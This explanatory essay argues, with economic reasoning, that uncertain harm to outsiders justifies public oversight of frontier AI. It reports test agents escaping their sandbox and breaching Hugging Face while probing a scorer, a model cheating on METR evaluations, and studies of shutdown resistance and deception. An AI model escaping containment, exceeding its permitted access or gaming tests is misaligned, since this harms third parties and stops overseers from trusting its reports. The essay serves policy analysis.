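# Uncertain risks and third-party harms of general-purpose AI as grounds for public oversight

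## What is the argument for public oversight, and what do its terms mean?

General-purpose AI means AI models and systems that can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming or analysing data, and that other people adapt to uses the developer did not choose. Frontier developers are the few companies that build the most capable of these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models benefit the companies that sell them and the customers who use them, but they can also harm people who do neither, for instance when a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers. Some researchers expect such harms to become catastrophic, while others expect them to be about as large as those earlier technologies caused.

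Several writers on AI policy argue that these two facts, harm to outsiders and ignorance of its size, are together a reason for stronger public oversight. They mean that a government body should have the power to obtain information about AI developers, check it, and require changes. The argument has five premises, each of which raises its own questions.

1. General-purpose AI can harm people outside the transaction between a developer and its customers. Anyone who doubts this has to ask which of its costs really fall on outsiders.
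2. Nobody can estimate the size of that harm reliably, and it may be very large. Here one needs to know why the risks are so hard to estimate, and whether the likelier outcome is catastrophic or modest.
3. Developers have too little reason to find out how large the harm is, or to hold back if it is large. This premise fails if liability, taxes or insurance can make them pay for what they cause.
4. Independent checking can reduce the uncertainty or the harm. Whether it can depends partly on a prior puzzle, namely whether not knowing counts for or against oversight at all.
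5. Some of that checking must be public. Private auditors are the obvious alternative.

The conclusion is that governments should build legal powers and auditing capacity, meaning the staff, skill, money, computing power and legal access that audits require. Someone who accepts all five premises could still doubt this conclusion, depending on how much capacity governments would need and how well their existing oversight is working.

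### The two grounds side by side

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses a comparison of nine industries to list the conditions that bear on who should audit advanced AI. The first is "risk uncertainty", defined as how predictable and clear the risks and the measures of risk are. The second is "potential for externalities", which covers how severe the harm would be and how exposed third parties are to it. When both are high, the paper argues, the auditor's independence matters more than speed or low cost, and public bodies should take part.

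On the first condition, they rate advanced AI as highly uncertain and note that a standards committee had a record 12 related requests under discussion. On the second, however, they call the degree of externality "debated and uncertain", catastrophic in some scenarios and rather low in others.

Given that concession, supporters of the argument can assume only that nobody can rule out large external harm. Stein and colleagues also measure uncertainty loosely, by the length of an industry's technical standards and how many are unfinished. This tracks how settled the methods of measurement are, and an industry with unfinished standards could still pose only trivial dangers. They also say that their cases describe who audits what and don't measure whether the audits worked.

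### Externality: Pigou's remedy and Coase's

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision or transaction that caused it. (A cost that users overlook and then bear themselves is an internality, which premise 1 does not cover.) Economists care about externalities because they can lead people to make decisions that leave society worse off. Suppose that releasing a new model is worth $100 million to the developer and its customers together, and that the expected cost to outsiders is $150 million. Because the developer and its customers don't pay the $150 million, the release goes ahead and leaves society as a whole $50 million worse off in expectation, even though nobody involved acted maliciously or misjudged their own interests.

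The English economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic account of such cases in *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920. One person provides a paid service to another and incidentally harms third parties, who have no way to enforce compensation. His examples include a landowner whose rabbits overrun the neighbour's fields and motor cars that wear out public roads. The buyer and seller cannot solve the problem by rewriting their contract, because the people harmed are not parties to it, but the state can solve it by taxing the activity. In the invented example, a developer facing a $150 million tax would cancel the release or look for a safer way to make it. If safeguards costing $60 million cut the outsiders' expected loss to $20 million, the developer would install them, pay $20 million in tax, and still gain $20 million.

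Two of Pigou's other points apply to AI. He thought that money incentives would sometimes not be enough, and that an authority may need direct control where many people's interests interlock, as in the layout of a town. He also counted benefits to outsiders, ranked those from scientific research among the most important, and proposed subsidies to encourage them. If the release in the example also brought outsiders $80 million worth of new knowledge, society would gain $30 million overall. Premise 1 therefore requires the harms to outweigh the benefits that outsiders receive for free.

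Ronald Coase criticised this way of thinking in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He argued that harm is reciprocal, because protecting the neighbours from a factory's smoke harms the factory, and that the task is to avoid the greater harm. He then showed that, if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would reach the best outcome whether or not the law made the one causing the damage liable. In his example, a rancher's third steer tramples another $3 worth of a farmer's crops. If the rancher is liable, keeping the steer costs him $3 in damages. If he is not, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to keep only two, which he gives up by keeping the third. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him. The same reasoning applies to the AI release. Outsiders would pay up to $150 million to stop it, and the developer and its customers would give it up for anything over $100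 million, so the two sides could agree to stop it without a tax.

The deal is hard to arrange because the parties have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps it. If $150 million is spread over 100 million people, each has only $1.50 at stake, which is too little to justify the effort. Each would also prefer to let the others pay. Worse, most of them do not know in advance that they will be harmed. For example, a patient does not know to bargain with an AI company over a future attack in which their hospital will lose its records.

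Coase called costless bargaining a very unrealistic assumption, and thought government regulation was particularly likely to help where, as with smoke, large numbers of people are involved. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, describes the bargaining story as a "convenient fiction" that Coase used to expose the flaws in Pigou's tradition. So it would be a mistake to cite Coase for the view that AI companies and the public can settle matters between themselves.

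Coase's stronger objection is that government intervention may not be the best response to an external cost. "All solutions have costs", he wrote; officials are fallible and work under political pressure, and sometimes the best course is to do nothing. Stein and colleagues, citing Pigou, write that externalities of this kind "require government intervention". Coase would disagree, because he saw an external cost as a reason to compare what markets, firms and governments would each do about it.

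### Risk and uncertainty

The $150 million in the invented example is an expected cost, which is a loss multiplied by its probability. Here, the loss is a $15 billion disaster with a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening. If the chance were one in a thousand, the expected cost would be $15 million and the release would leave society $85 million better off. The break-even point is a chance of one in 150. Whether the release is a good idea depends on the probability of disaster, and nobody has a reliable figure for that probability for advanced AI.

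Writers on this subject still use the distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) between "risk", for dangers that people can measure, and "uncertainty", for those they cannot. An insurer with records of thousands of house fires faces risk, but an official who wonders whether next year's model will help somebody make a pathogen faces uncertainty, because there is no long run of similar cases to count. Writers now also use "uncertainty" for situations in which people cannot list the possible outcomes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by an international group of experts, lists measurements of how severe, common and imminent the emerging risks are among the gaps in the evidence.

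Knight cared about uncertainty because he thought it explained profit, and his theory helps to show why premises 1 and 2 need each other. If the uncertain losses fell only on a developer's owners, they would be gambling with their own money, as every entrepreneur does. If the losses fell on outsiders but everyone knew their size, a tax or a court award could in principle deal with them. General-purpose AI may create losses that are both uncertain and borne by outsiders. The owners then collect the profit while outsiders bear part of the uncertainty, and a tax office would not know what to charge. The case for investigation starts from this lack of knowledge, though investigators may be unable to estimate the losses either.

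### Why developers might check too little

A company that will not pay for a loss gains little by measuring it. Suppose a $5 million test could reveal whether the chance of the disaster is one in a hundred or one in a thousand. The developer and its customers stand to gain the same $100 million either way, so a developer that cared only about profit would not buy the test. Real companies do buy such tests, because they care about their reputation, fear lawsuits or employ people with moral convictions. Premise 3 requires only that they buy fewer than outsiders would want.

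Competition may widen the gap. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a fierce contest for market dominance in which short-term pressure conflicts with long-term safety. The *International AI Safety Report* is more cautious, and notes only that some people have argued that developers' incentives fit poorly with thorough risk assessment.

Even if the premise is true, a rule can make matters worse, as Coase warned. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which an AI provider and the firms that build products on the provider's AI each choose how much to invest in safety. In this model, a legal minimum on the safety of those products raises the provider's safety investment and does not lower anyone else's. But it can raise or lower industry profit and welfare, and an overly strict minimum may push the provider out of the market.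 These results depend on the model's assumptions.

### Oversight, audit, licence and ban

People who accept all five premises can still want different things, since talk of "regulating AI" runs together measures of very different force.

| Measure | What it involves | What its supporters must show |
|---|---|---|
| Public oversight | A government body can obtain information, check it and require changes | A better-informed government could prevent some of the harm to outsiders |
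| Audit | Somebody outside the developer's line of command checks its systems, security and practices against a standard or against its own claims | Outsiders can discover things that the developer would miss or keep quiet |
| Licence | The developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model | A regulator can tell acceptable models from unacceptable ones in advance, and its errors and delays cost less than the harm it prevents |
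| Prohibition | Nobody may build or release models of a certain kind | No test or safeguard would make the activity worth its expected cost |

A government can have some of the information it needs for oversight but lack the power to act on it. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) identified this problem in the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers of the largest models to report their plans, security measures and results of tests for dangerous capabilities. But Anderljung and Korinek wrote that it was unclear what the government could have done if the Department of Commerce had learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

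Audits, for their part, need no government at all. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define the practice as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, on the strength of deep and secure access to non-public information. They distrust companies that check "their own homework", and they want mostly private auditors to do the checking, so that nobody has to rely entirely on the skill and agility of governments. They still ask for a body with government-approved standards to discipline the auditors. In effect they accept premise 4 in full and premise 5 in a weak form. (An evaluation, in the narrower sense of a test of what a model can do or tends to do, is one of an auditor's tools. Stein and colleagues use "audit" more loosely, for exploratory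 tests and monitoring as well.)

It is harder to say how much audits would achieve. The *International AI Safety Report* found few external assessments of whether developers keep to their own safety frameworks, and no standardised external audits, so the case for premise 4 relies heavily on evidence from other industries. An audit may also establish that a company tested its model as promised without making the probability of a disaster any clearer.

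Licensing reverses the default, because the developer has to wait for approval. Anderljung and Korinek treat it as one of several building blocks, separate from technical standards and from rules that let regulators see what companies are doing. For the riskiest systems, they suggest that companies should have to make a "safety case" showing a regulator that a system poses no unacceptable risk. Their reasons are that the stakes are high and that industry has far more technical expertise than the regulator. This requires more of the regulator than an audit does, since someone must set a threshold for approval. Premise 2 makes that difficult, because if nobody can estimate the harm, a licensing office will refuse some harmless models and approve some dangerous ones, and it may not learn which decisions were wrong.

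Supporters of a ban have to make an even stronger claim, that the danger is great enough to outweigh the lost benefits and that no available check could separate safe releases from dangerous ones. In the hypothetical calculation, a ban would forfeit $85 million of benefit if the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. Someone who is only uncertain how large the danger is has a reason to support a check, but not yet a ban.

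## Which costs of general-purpose AI fall on outsiders?

General-purpose AI can harm outsiders in several ways. An AI agent, a system that takes many actions on its own to carry out a task, can exceed its instructions and damage someone else's property. A user can deliberately use a model to harm someone. People who have not been attacked may still have to pay for better defences, and whole societies may face more fraud, less reliable information or more expensive electricity. A developer that rushes can also push its rivals to take less care, which increases the danger for everyone else. The evidence is strongest for agents that exceed their instructions, because investigators have examined one such case, from July 2026, in detail.

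### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software, and it had switched off some of its products' usual safeguards for the test. It intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. But some of the tasks had no solution, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that got stuck began to look for help outside the test. They found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another, and from 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems without any human telling them to.

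OpenAI opened its records to researchers from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. OpenAI had said in July that the models were trying to get the test's answers, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that their main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already worked out the answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI had never built that check, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents continued even after noting that attacking an outside company went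 beyond their task.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine and could redact what they published. They relied heavily on AI tools to read the records, and they describe these tools as often unreliable. Their account of why the agents acted as they did is therefore less certain than the breach itself, which Hugging Face had detected independently.

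The two companies learned of these events at very different times. The dates below come from OpenAI, from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training left messages for one another and reached the internet without permission | Late in the month, an OpenAI team noticed both |
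| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator rights over an internal OpenAI service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty let the evaluation continue |
| 4–8 July | Heavy agent activity put that service out of action | OpenAI's security team rebuilt the service, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new message board and, from 11 July, attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know of the attack |
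| 16 July | Agents were by now probing OpenAI's own network again | Hugging Face, which had stopped the intrusion that week, made it public without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19–21 July | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate, to connect the activity with Hugging Face on 20 July and to disclose its role the next day |

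OpenAI thus had signs of trouble about six weeks before the attack, while Hugging Face had none. OpenAI has conceded that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI eventually found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack.

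The missed warnings do not prove premise 3, that developers have too little reason to look for harm to others. OpenAI's agents had also knocked out one of its own services, and they went on to read 956 of its stored secrets, so the company had strong selfish reasons to investigate. It still failed to connect the signs. It says this happened because the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May. Stronger incentives might have prevented that failure of communication, but the case does not show that they would have.

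### Who bore the cost, and how much was it?

Hugging Face had no part in the test and had not agreed to any risk from it. Axios reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face had to replace credentials, hire outside forensic specialists and report the intrusion to law enforcement, and its staff worked around the clock. It also rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which summarises the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). It did so partly because staff could not always tell the test code the agents had left behind from malicious software designed to stay hidden.

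The harm spread beyond Hugging Face. The agents took over a program that a customer of Modal, another cloud company, was running. In an update to its first statement on the breach, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, two of them to support the attack. None of the account holders had agreed to this either. Most Hugging Face users suffered little harm, however. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, relays a statement that five datasets, apparently connected with the test, were the only customer content the agents reached.

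The damage was an external cost of OpenAI's test even though, as a follower of Coase might point out, the victims contributed to it. Hugging Face had flaws in its software, and some of its users had left their credentials exposed on the internet. Both could have taken more care, which affects who could have prevented the damage most cheaply and perhaps who should pay for it. The agents were not malicious, but neither were the rabbits in Pigou's example, and the damage is an external cost in both cases. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped to write its technical account of the breach, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

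Hugging Face's disclosure gives no cost for the clean-up, and the sums reported in the press measure other things. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, asked three experts what OpenAI's investigation had cost. OpenAI had used 3 million hours of processing on specialised chips, which the experts valued at between $4 million and $15 million. That cost fell on the company that caused the harm, and it may not have been extra spending, since OpenAI could have diverted the chips from its research. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI for computing power worth $100 million so that Hugging Face's community could build defences. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* reported that OpenAI had not publicly agreed. Because the request was for future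 protection, it is a poor measure of past losses. An estimate of the external cost would have to include Hugging Face's staff time, forensic fees, rebuilt machines and lost business, as well as the time and losses of everyone else the agents affected.

### What the 2026 incidents prove

In the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta reported similar accidents, in which their models hacked real systems during tests before release. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that models had entered three organisations' systems during tests dating back to April. It found these cases by searching its own records, which suggests that the number of known incidents depends partly on how hard developers look. Companies that have not searched may have undiscovered cases.

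These incidents settle the most basic doubt about premise 1, because AI agents harmed organisations that had not consented, and more than one developer was responsible. They don't show how often this happens with ordinary products, since the developers were testing models, in OpenAI's case with reduced safeguards. They also don't prove that the harm will become catastrophic. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", and one of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major one that might be the last. Both are judgements about what more capable agents might do later. Schneier compares the breach with the Morris worm, a self-copying program that escaped its author's control in 1988 and disrupted much of the early internet. On that comparison, experiments that escape and harm outsiders are an old problem in computing, and the world has survived earlier ones.

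### Deliberate misuse

When a user attacks somebody with the help of a model, the victim is clearly an outsider, but it is harder to decide how much of the loss to attribute to AI. The unsigned online summary *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, for example, describes a single operator who used two AI platforms against nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks and reached about 195 million taxpayer records and 220 million Mexico City civil records. Both figures exceed Mexico's population, so they can't be the number of victims, and an unsigned summary is weak evidence for either.

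Even if the figures are right, AI is responsible only for the harm that the operator would not have caused without it. If a criminal would have caused $10 million of damage with older tools but causes $30 million with a model's help, the model's external cost is $20 million. According to the summary, a campaign on this scale used to need a team. If that is true, most of AI's contribution may come from attacks that would otherwise have been too expensive for anyone to attempt. Hugging Face similarly says that autonomous tools lower the cost of long, complicated campaigns.

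### The cost of defence

Other people's AI can create work and expense even for people who are never attacked. After the breach, Hugging Face recommended that its users replace their access tokens, which work like passwords for programs, and check their accounts for unusual activity. If a million people each spent ten minutes on this, they would lose about 167,000 hours of work. The Cloud Security Alliance, according to Red Sky Alliance, advises organisations to plant fake credentials as traps and prepare to respond almost as fast as an AI agent can act. Hugging Face suggests that they keep a capable model ready on their own machines. A large bank can absorb such expenses, but they are harder on the volunteers who maintain free software that thousands of companies use, because every report of a flaw takes their time, even if it is wrong.

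Some of this spending would have been worthwhile anyway. OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a commercial software tool, and OpenAI then reported it to the tool's maker. Repairing the flaw took unplanned work, but a criminal might have found it first. Only part of the repair's cost should therefore count as harm done by AI.

### Diffuse social costs

The remaining harms are spread across so many people that few could say what they have lost. For *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 academic documents and found 13 categories of large-scale risk, including damage to the environment, the economy, democracy and the information people rely on. They record what academics have written without judging how plausible the risks are, but they observe that such harms tend to build up gradually and seldom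 have a single source.

The harm from false information is hard to trace. One fake news article may waste a minute of its reader's time, but if there are millions of them, readers begin to distrust genuine articles too, and honest publishers lose readers even though nobody targeted them. Fraud also affects people who were not targeted. When someone sends money to a criminal using a cloned voice, the victim loses the money, and the bank's other customers face extra checks and delays on every transfer.

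Higher electricity bills are a less straightforward example. If data centres bid up the price of power, households lose money and the owners of power stations gain it. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, and it does not by itself leave society as a whole worse off. It may still be unfair, and a government may want to compensate the losers. Data centres do impose an external cost in Pigou's sense if the extra power stations pollute the air, or if the electricity company builds new lines for data centres and charges everybody for them. Effects on jobs can be similar to higher bills, because some of what workers lose in wages may reach customers as lower prices.

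Diffuse harms could be the largest, but they give only limited support for auditing developers. An auditor who examines one company's model will learn little about whether a country's citizens still trust what they read. Finding that out would take social statistics collected over years, and the answer would depend on many companies' products.

### Costs that users bear themselves

Many complaints about AI concern internalities, which are costs that fall on the users themselves. Someone may lose savings by following a chatbot's bad advice, or a student may never learn to write because a model writes every essay. These harms can be serious, but the user chose the product and can stop using it. Better information or a warning may therefore be enough, and firmer measures face the objection that adults should be free to take risks with their own lives. Hugging Face was an outsider, so a warning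 label on OpenAI's products would not have protected it.

A single act can harm both the user and outsiders. If a company lets an AI agent operate freely on its own computers and the agent deletes customer records, the company has overlooked a danger to itself and also harmed its customers. If a person becomes dependent on a chatbot and can no longer work, relatives may have to support them. Premise 1 covers only the losses to the customers and relatives.

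### Racing as an externality

Suppose that a developer wants another three months to test a model, but a rival has just announced a release. The developer may decide that it cannot afford the wait. The rival's speed has then exposed the public to a less well-tested model, and the rival pays nothing for that. (The sales that the slower company loses are part of ordinary competition, and are no reason for oversight.)

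Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models an extreme form of this problem mathematically. Two players race to develop artificial general intelligence, which would match or exceed people at all mental tasks. The winner takes nearly everything, but if the technology goes wrong, both players suffer the disaster, whoever released it. In the full model, each player chooses when to release the technology as its value changes over time, but a simplified version with invented numbers is enough to show the main step.

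Suppose the prize for releasing first is $100 billion, the chance of disaster is 10 per cent, and a disaster would cost each of the two players $2 trillion. A player who releases first can expect 90 per cent of $100 billion minus 10 per cent of $2 trillion, a loss of $110 billion. A player who waits while the other releases gets no prize and faces the same danger, for an expected loss of $200 billion. Releasing first is $90 billion better, so both players want to do it, even though their combined expected loss is $310 billion and would be zero if neither released. In symbols, with V for the prize, p for the chance of disaster and D for its cost to each player, going first is worth (1 − p)V − pD and going second is worth −pD. The difference, (1 − p)V, does not depend on D, so doubling the cost of the disaster would not make either player more cautious.

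Tan's players would suffer from the disaster themselves, unlike a factory owner whose smoke only the neighbours breathe. They still race because each expects the other to cause the disaster anyway. Each also ignores the other's losses, so their combined loss is twice what either player counts, and the total would be higher still with the rest of humanity included.

This argument assumes that the rival will release anyway, and just as dangerously. If one player's restraint would persuade the other to hold back, both could expect zero instead of a loss. Tan acknowledges that a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins, allows stable cooperation when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Commercial competition is also rarely winner-takes-all. Tan predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race. OpenAI slowed some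 of its research and delayed its next model, Astra, after the Hugging Face breach, which is some evidence against him. But the delay was short, since OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, and one company's conduct over a summer cannot settle whether he is right.

### Benefits to outsiders, and harms that can be separated from them

Outsiders also gain from AI without paying for it. Once the maker of Artifactory fixes the flaws that OpenAI's models found, every company that installs the fix is safer. Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion, and its AI agents worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. That protected its users as well as the company.

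In the best-known estimate of how much value innovators leave to others, a 2004 study of the American economy from 1948 to 2001, the economist William Nordhaus found that innovators captured only about 2 per cent of the value their innovations created. If AI follows the same pattern, its benefits to everybody else will far exceed developers' profits. However, much of the remaining 98 per cent went to customers through lower prices, and customers are not outsiders to the transaction. The estimate is also an average over half a century of technologies, few of which could be used to break into strangers' computers. It is a good reason not to judge AI's value by its developers' profits, but it does not show whether outsiders as a group gain more than they lose.

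Suppose a model brings outsiders $500 million in benefits and does them $100 million of harm. If the only choice were whether to release or ban the model, the benefits would count in favour of releasing it. But if a $10 million safeguard would prevent $80 million of the harm and leave the benefits intact, adding it would make society $70 million better off. The gain would be the same if the benefits were ten times as large. The case for a safeguard therefore depends on what it costs and prevents, rather than on whether the model's total benefits exceed its total harms.

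The Hugging Face breach was a separable harm of this kind. OpenAI was testing its models to learn what they could do and which safeguards they needed, and that knowledge may protect the public. It could have learned the same things in a better-isolated test, and it has since begun to build more isolated ones. Oversight could also endanger outsiders if it required developers to test dangerous abilities but nobody checked how they contained the tests.

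Other harms are harder to separate from the benefits. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender submitting attack code for analysis from an attacker. Hugging Face had to switch to a model that it could download and run on its own computers. Safety filters can therefore block defensive work, and stricter ones might do more harm than good. One remedy is to give vetted defenders access with fewer restrictions, and OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to such a programme after the breach.

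## Why are the risks so hard to estimate?

Estimating how much harm a new model will do to third parties requires knowing what people will use it for, what it can do, how it behaves when nobody is testing it, and how much damage would follow. Researchers have measured parts of this, but their measurements are narrow, and several changed greatly when the testers altered one detail of the method.

### No fixed list of hazards

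A bank that buys software to predict which borrowers will default can try it on past loans and count the errors. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that such a test has a clear target and a limited scope, and that a second evaluator can repeat it and get the same result. A general-purpose model has no single task, so evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning, typically with multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions that bear little resemblance to how people use the model. Customers then change its behaviour with their own instructions and further training. Wang and colleagues think many of its eventual uses are hard, if not impossible, for the developer to foresee.

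Harms too rare to show up in testing can still be common once a system has many users. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, at least 700 million people use the leading AI systems every week. If each of them made one request a week, and one request in a million led to serious harm to somebody else, there would be 700 cases a week. Yet a developer that tested 10,000 typical requests before release would have a 99 per cent chance of seeing none.

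This problem is worst for diffuse harms, where nobody knows in advance what to look for. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can break into a company's network has a clear target, and can build a network and let the model try. But the result depends on how the evaluator runs the test.

### One model, several scores

METR, which helped investigate the breach of Hugging Face, measures AI agents by their "time horizon". According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives an agent over 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, and works out the length of task that the agent completes half the time. An agent that completes most two-hour tasks, half of the eight-hour ones and few longer ones has a time horizon of eight hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*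 (2026) stresses that these are hours of human work, so the agent itself may need only minutes.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it submitted drafts with code that revealed the contents of the hidden tests. The time horizon estimate therefore depended on how METR treated these attempts.

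| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given, since METR's tasks cannot measure horizons this long |

The top of the middle range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The spread is so wide because a few long tasks determine where the model's success rate falls below half. If those tasks are left out, or all marked as successes, METR has to extrapolate far beyond the longest task it set.

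How to score cheating depends on the question. A customer who wants honest work should count it as failure. Someone worried about break-ins might not, because getting round restrictions is part of what an attacker does. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still judged, from the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research.

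The software that connects a model to a test, called a harness, can matter as much as the scoring. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals players must work out without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September 2026, reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard harness, where it could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. It scored 99.9 per cent in a harness that preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. With its reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7 per cent in the second harness. The 99.9 per cent run cost about $19,000, against $26,000 for the 62.7 per cent run.

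OpenAI had noticed the effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. With the two settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. Journalists later compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the lower score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in that harness, which is still a large improvement.

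A low score therefore shows only what a model did in one set-up, and customers or criminals may find a set-up in which it performs better after release. A high score is also limited evidence of what a model can do in the real world. ARC Prize, for example, notes that its games have fixed rules and goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

### From the test to the laboratory

A test can understate what a model can do if it uses the wrong harness. Tests can also overstate how much a model would help someone in practice. AI models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge, which has raised fears that they could help beginners make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, examined that fear in a laboratory with 153 people who had little or no experience of such work.

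In an eight-week study in the summer of 2025, 77 participants could use leading AI models and the internet, while 76 could use only the internet. They worked without guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three central tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The assessors did not know who had used AI. Four participants with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three central tasks.

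With so few successes, the effect of AI is very uncertain. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is also compatible with no effect. But the participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

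The researchers planned the trial assuming that AI would raise the success rate from about 19 to 40 per cent. Specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed had expected 12 and 27 per cent. Both predictions were far too high. At the success rates the researchers saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

It is the largest trial of its kind, but its participants used models that are now old, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available only for the last two weeks. Astra followed a year later. Other features could bias the result in either direction. The models ran without some of their usual safety filters, and nobody had to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so real beginners might do worse. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and trained biologists or people with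 specialised AI tools might do better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the mismatch between how models perform in tests before release and how useful or risky they are in the real world. Some tests have become so easy that they no longer separate the best models from the rest. When experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour, the results depend on who takes part, what instructions they have and how many attempts they make. Even if they find nothing, the model may still be dangerous. Companies and governments nevertheless rely partly on such tests when they decide about releases. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

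This gap has not closed. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim edition of the same series, already described the abilities of general-purpose AI as difficult to estimate reliably. By the 2026 edition, reliable testing before release had become harder. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) makes the same point and adds that a safeguard may never have been tested with the permissions and software a model has in actual use. People can then lose control of a system even if it has not become more capable.

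### Evidence about loss of control

Even a perfect test of what a model can do would not show what it will do. For the fear that AI systems will escape human control, researchers need evidence about both. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies. By loss of control they mean that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. They looked for eight properties that could contribute to it:

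- acting independently towards goals
- making working copies of itself
- pursuing the wrong goal in new circumstances
- persuading people
- exploiting flaws in the rewards used to train it
- resisting shutdown
- understanding its own situation
- deceiving people strategically

Three of the researchers graded every study on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether the test measures the property at all. A model that recognises a published test question, for example, may have memorised it. Content validity is whether the test covers all the important parts of the property. The studies of resistance to shutdown, for instance, tested how models respond to a sudden threat, but not whether they slowly gather resources. External validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment, and no study received the top grade for that.

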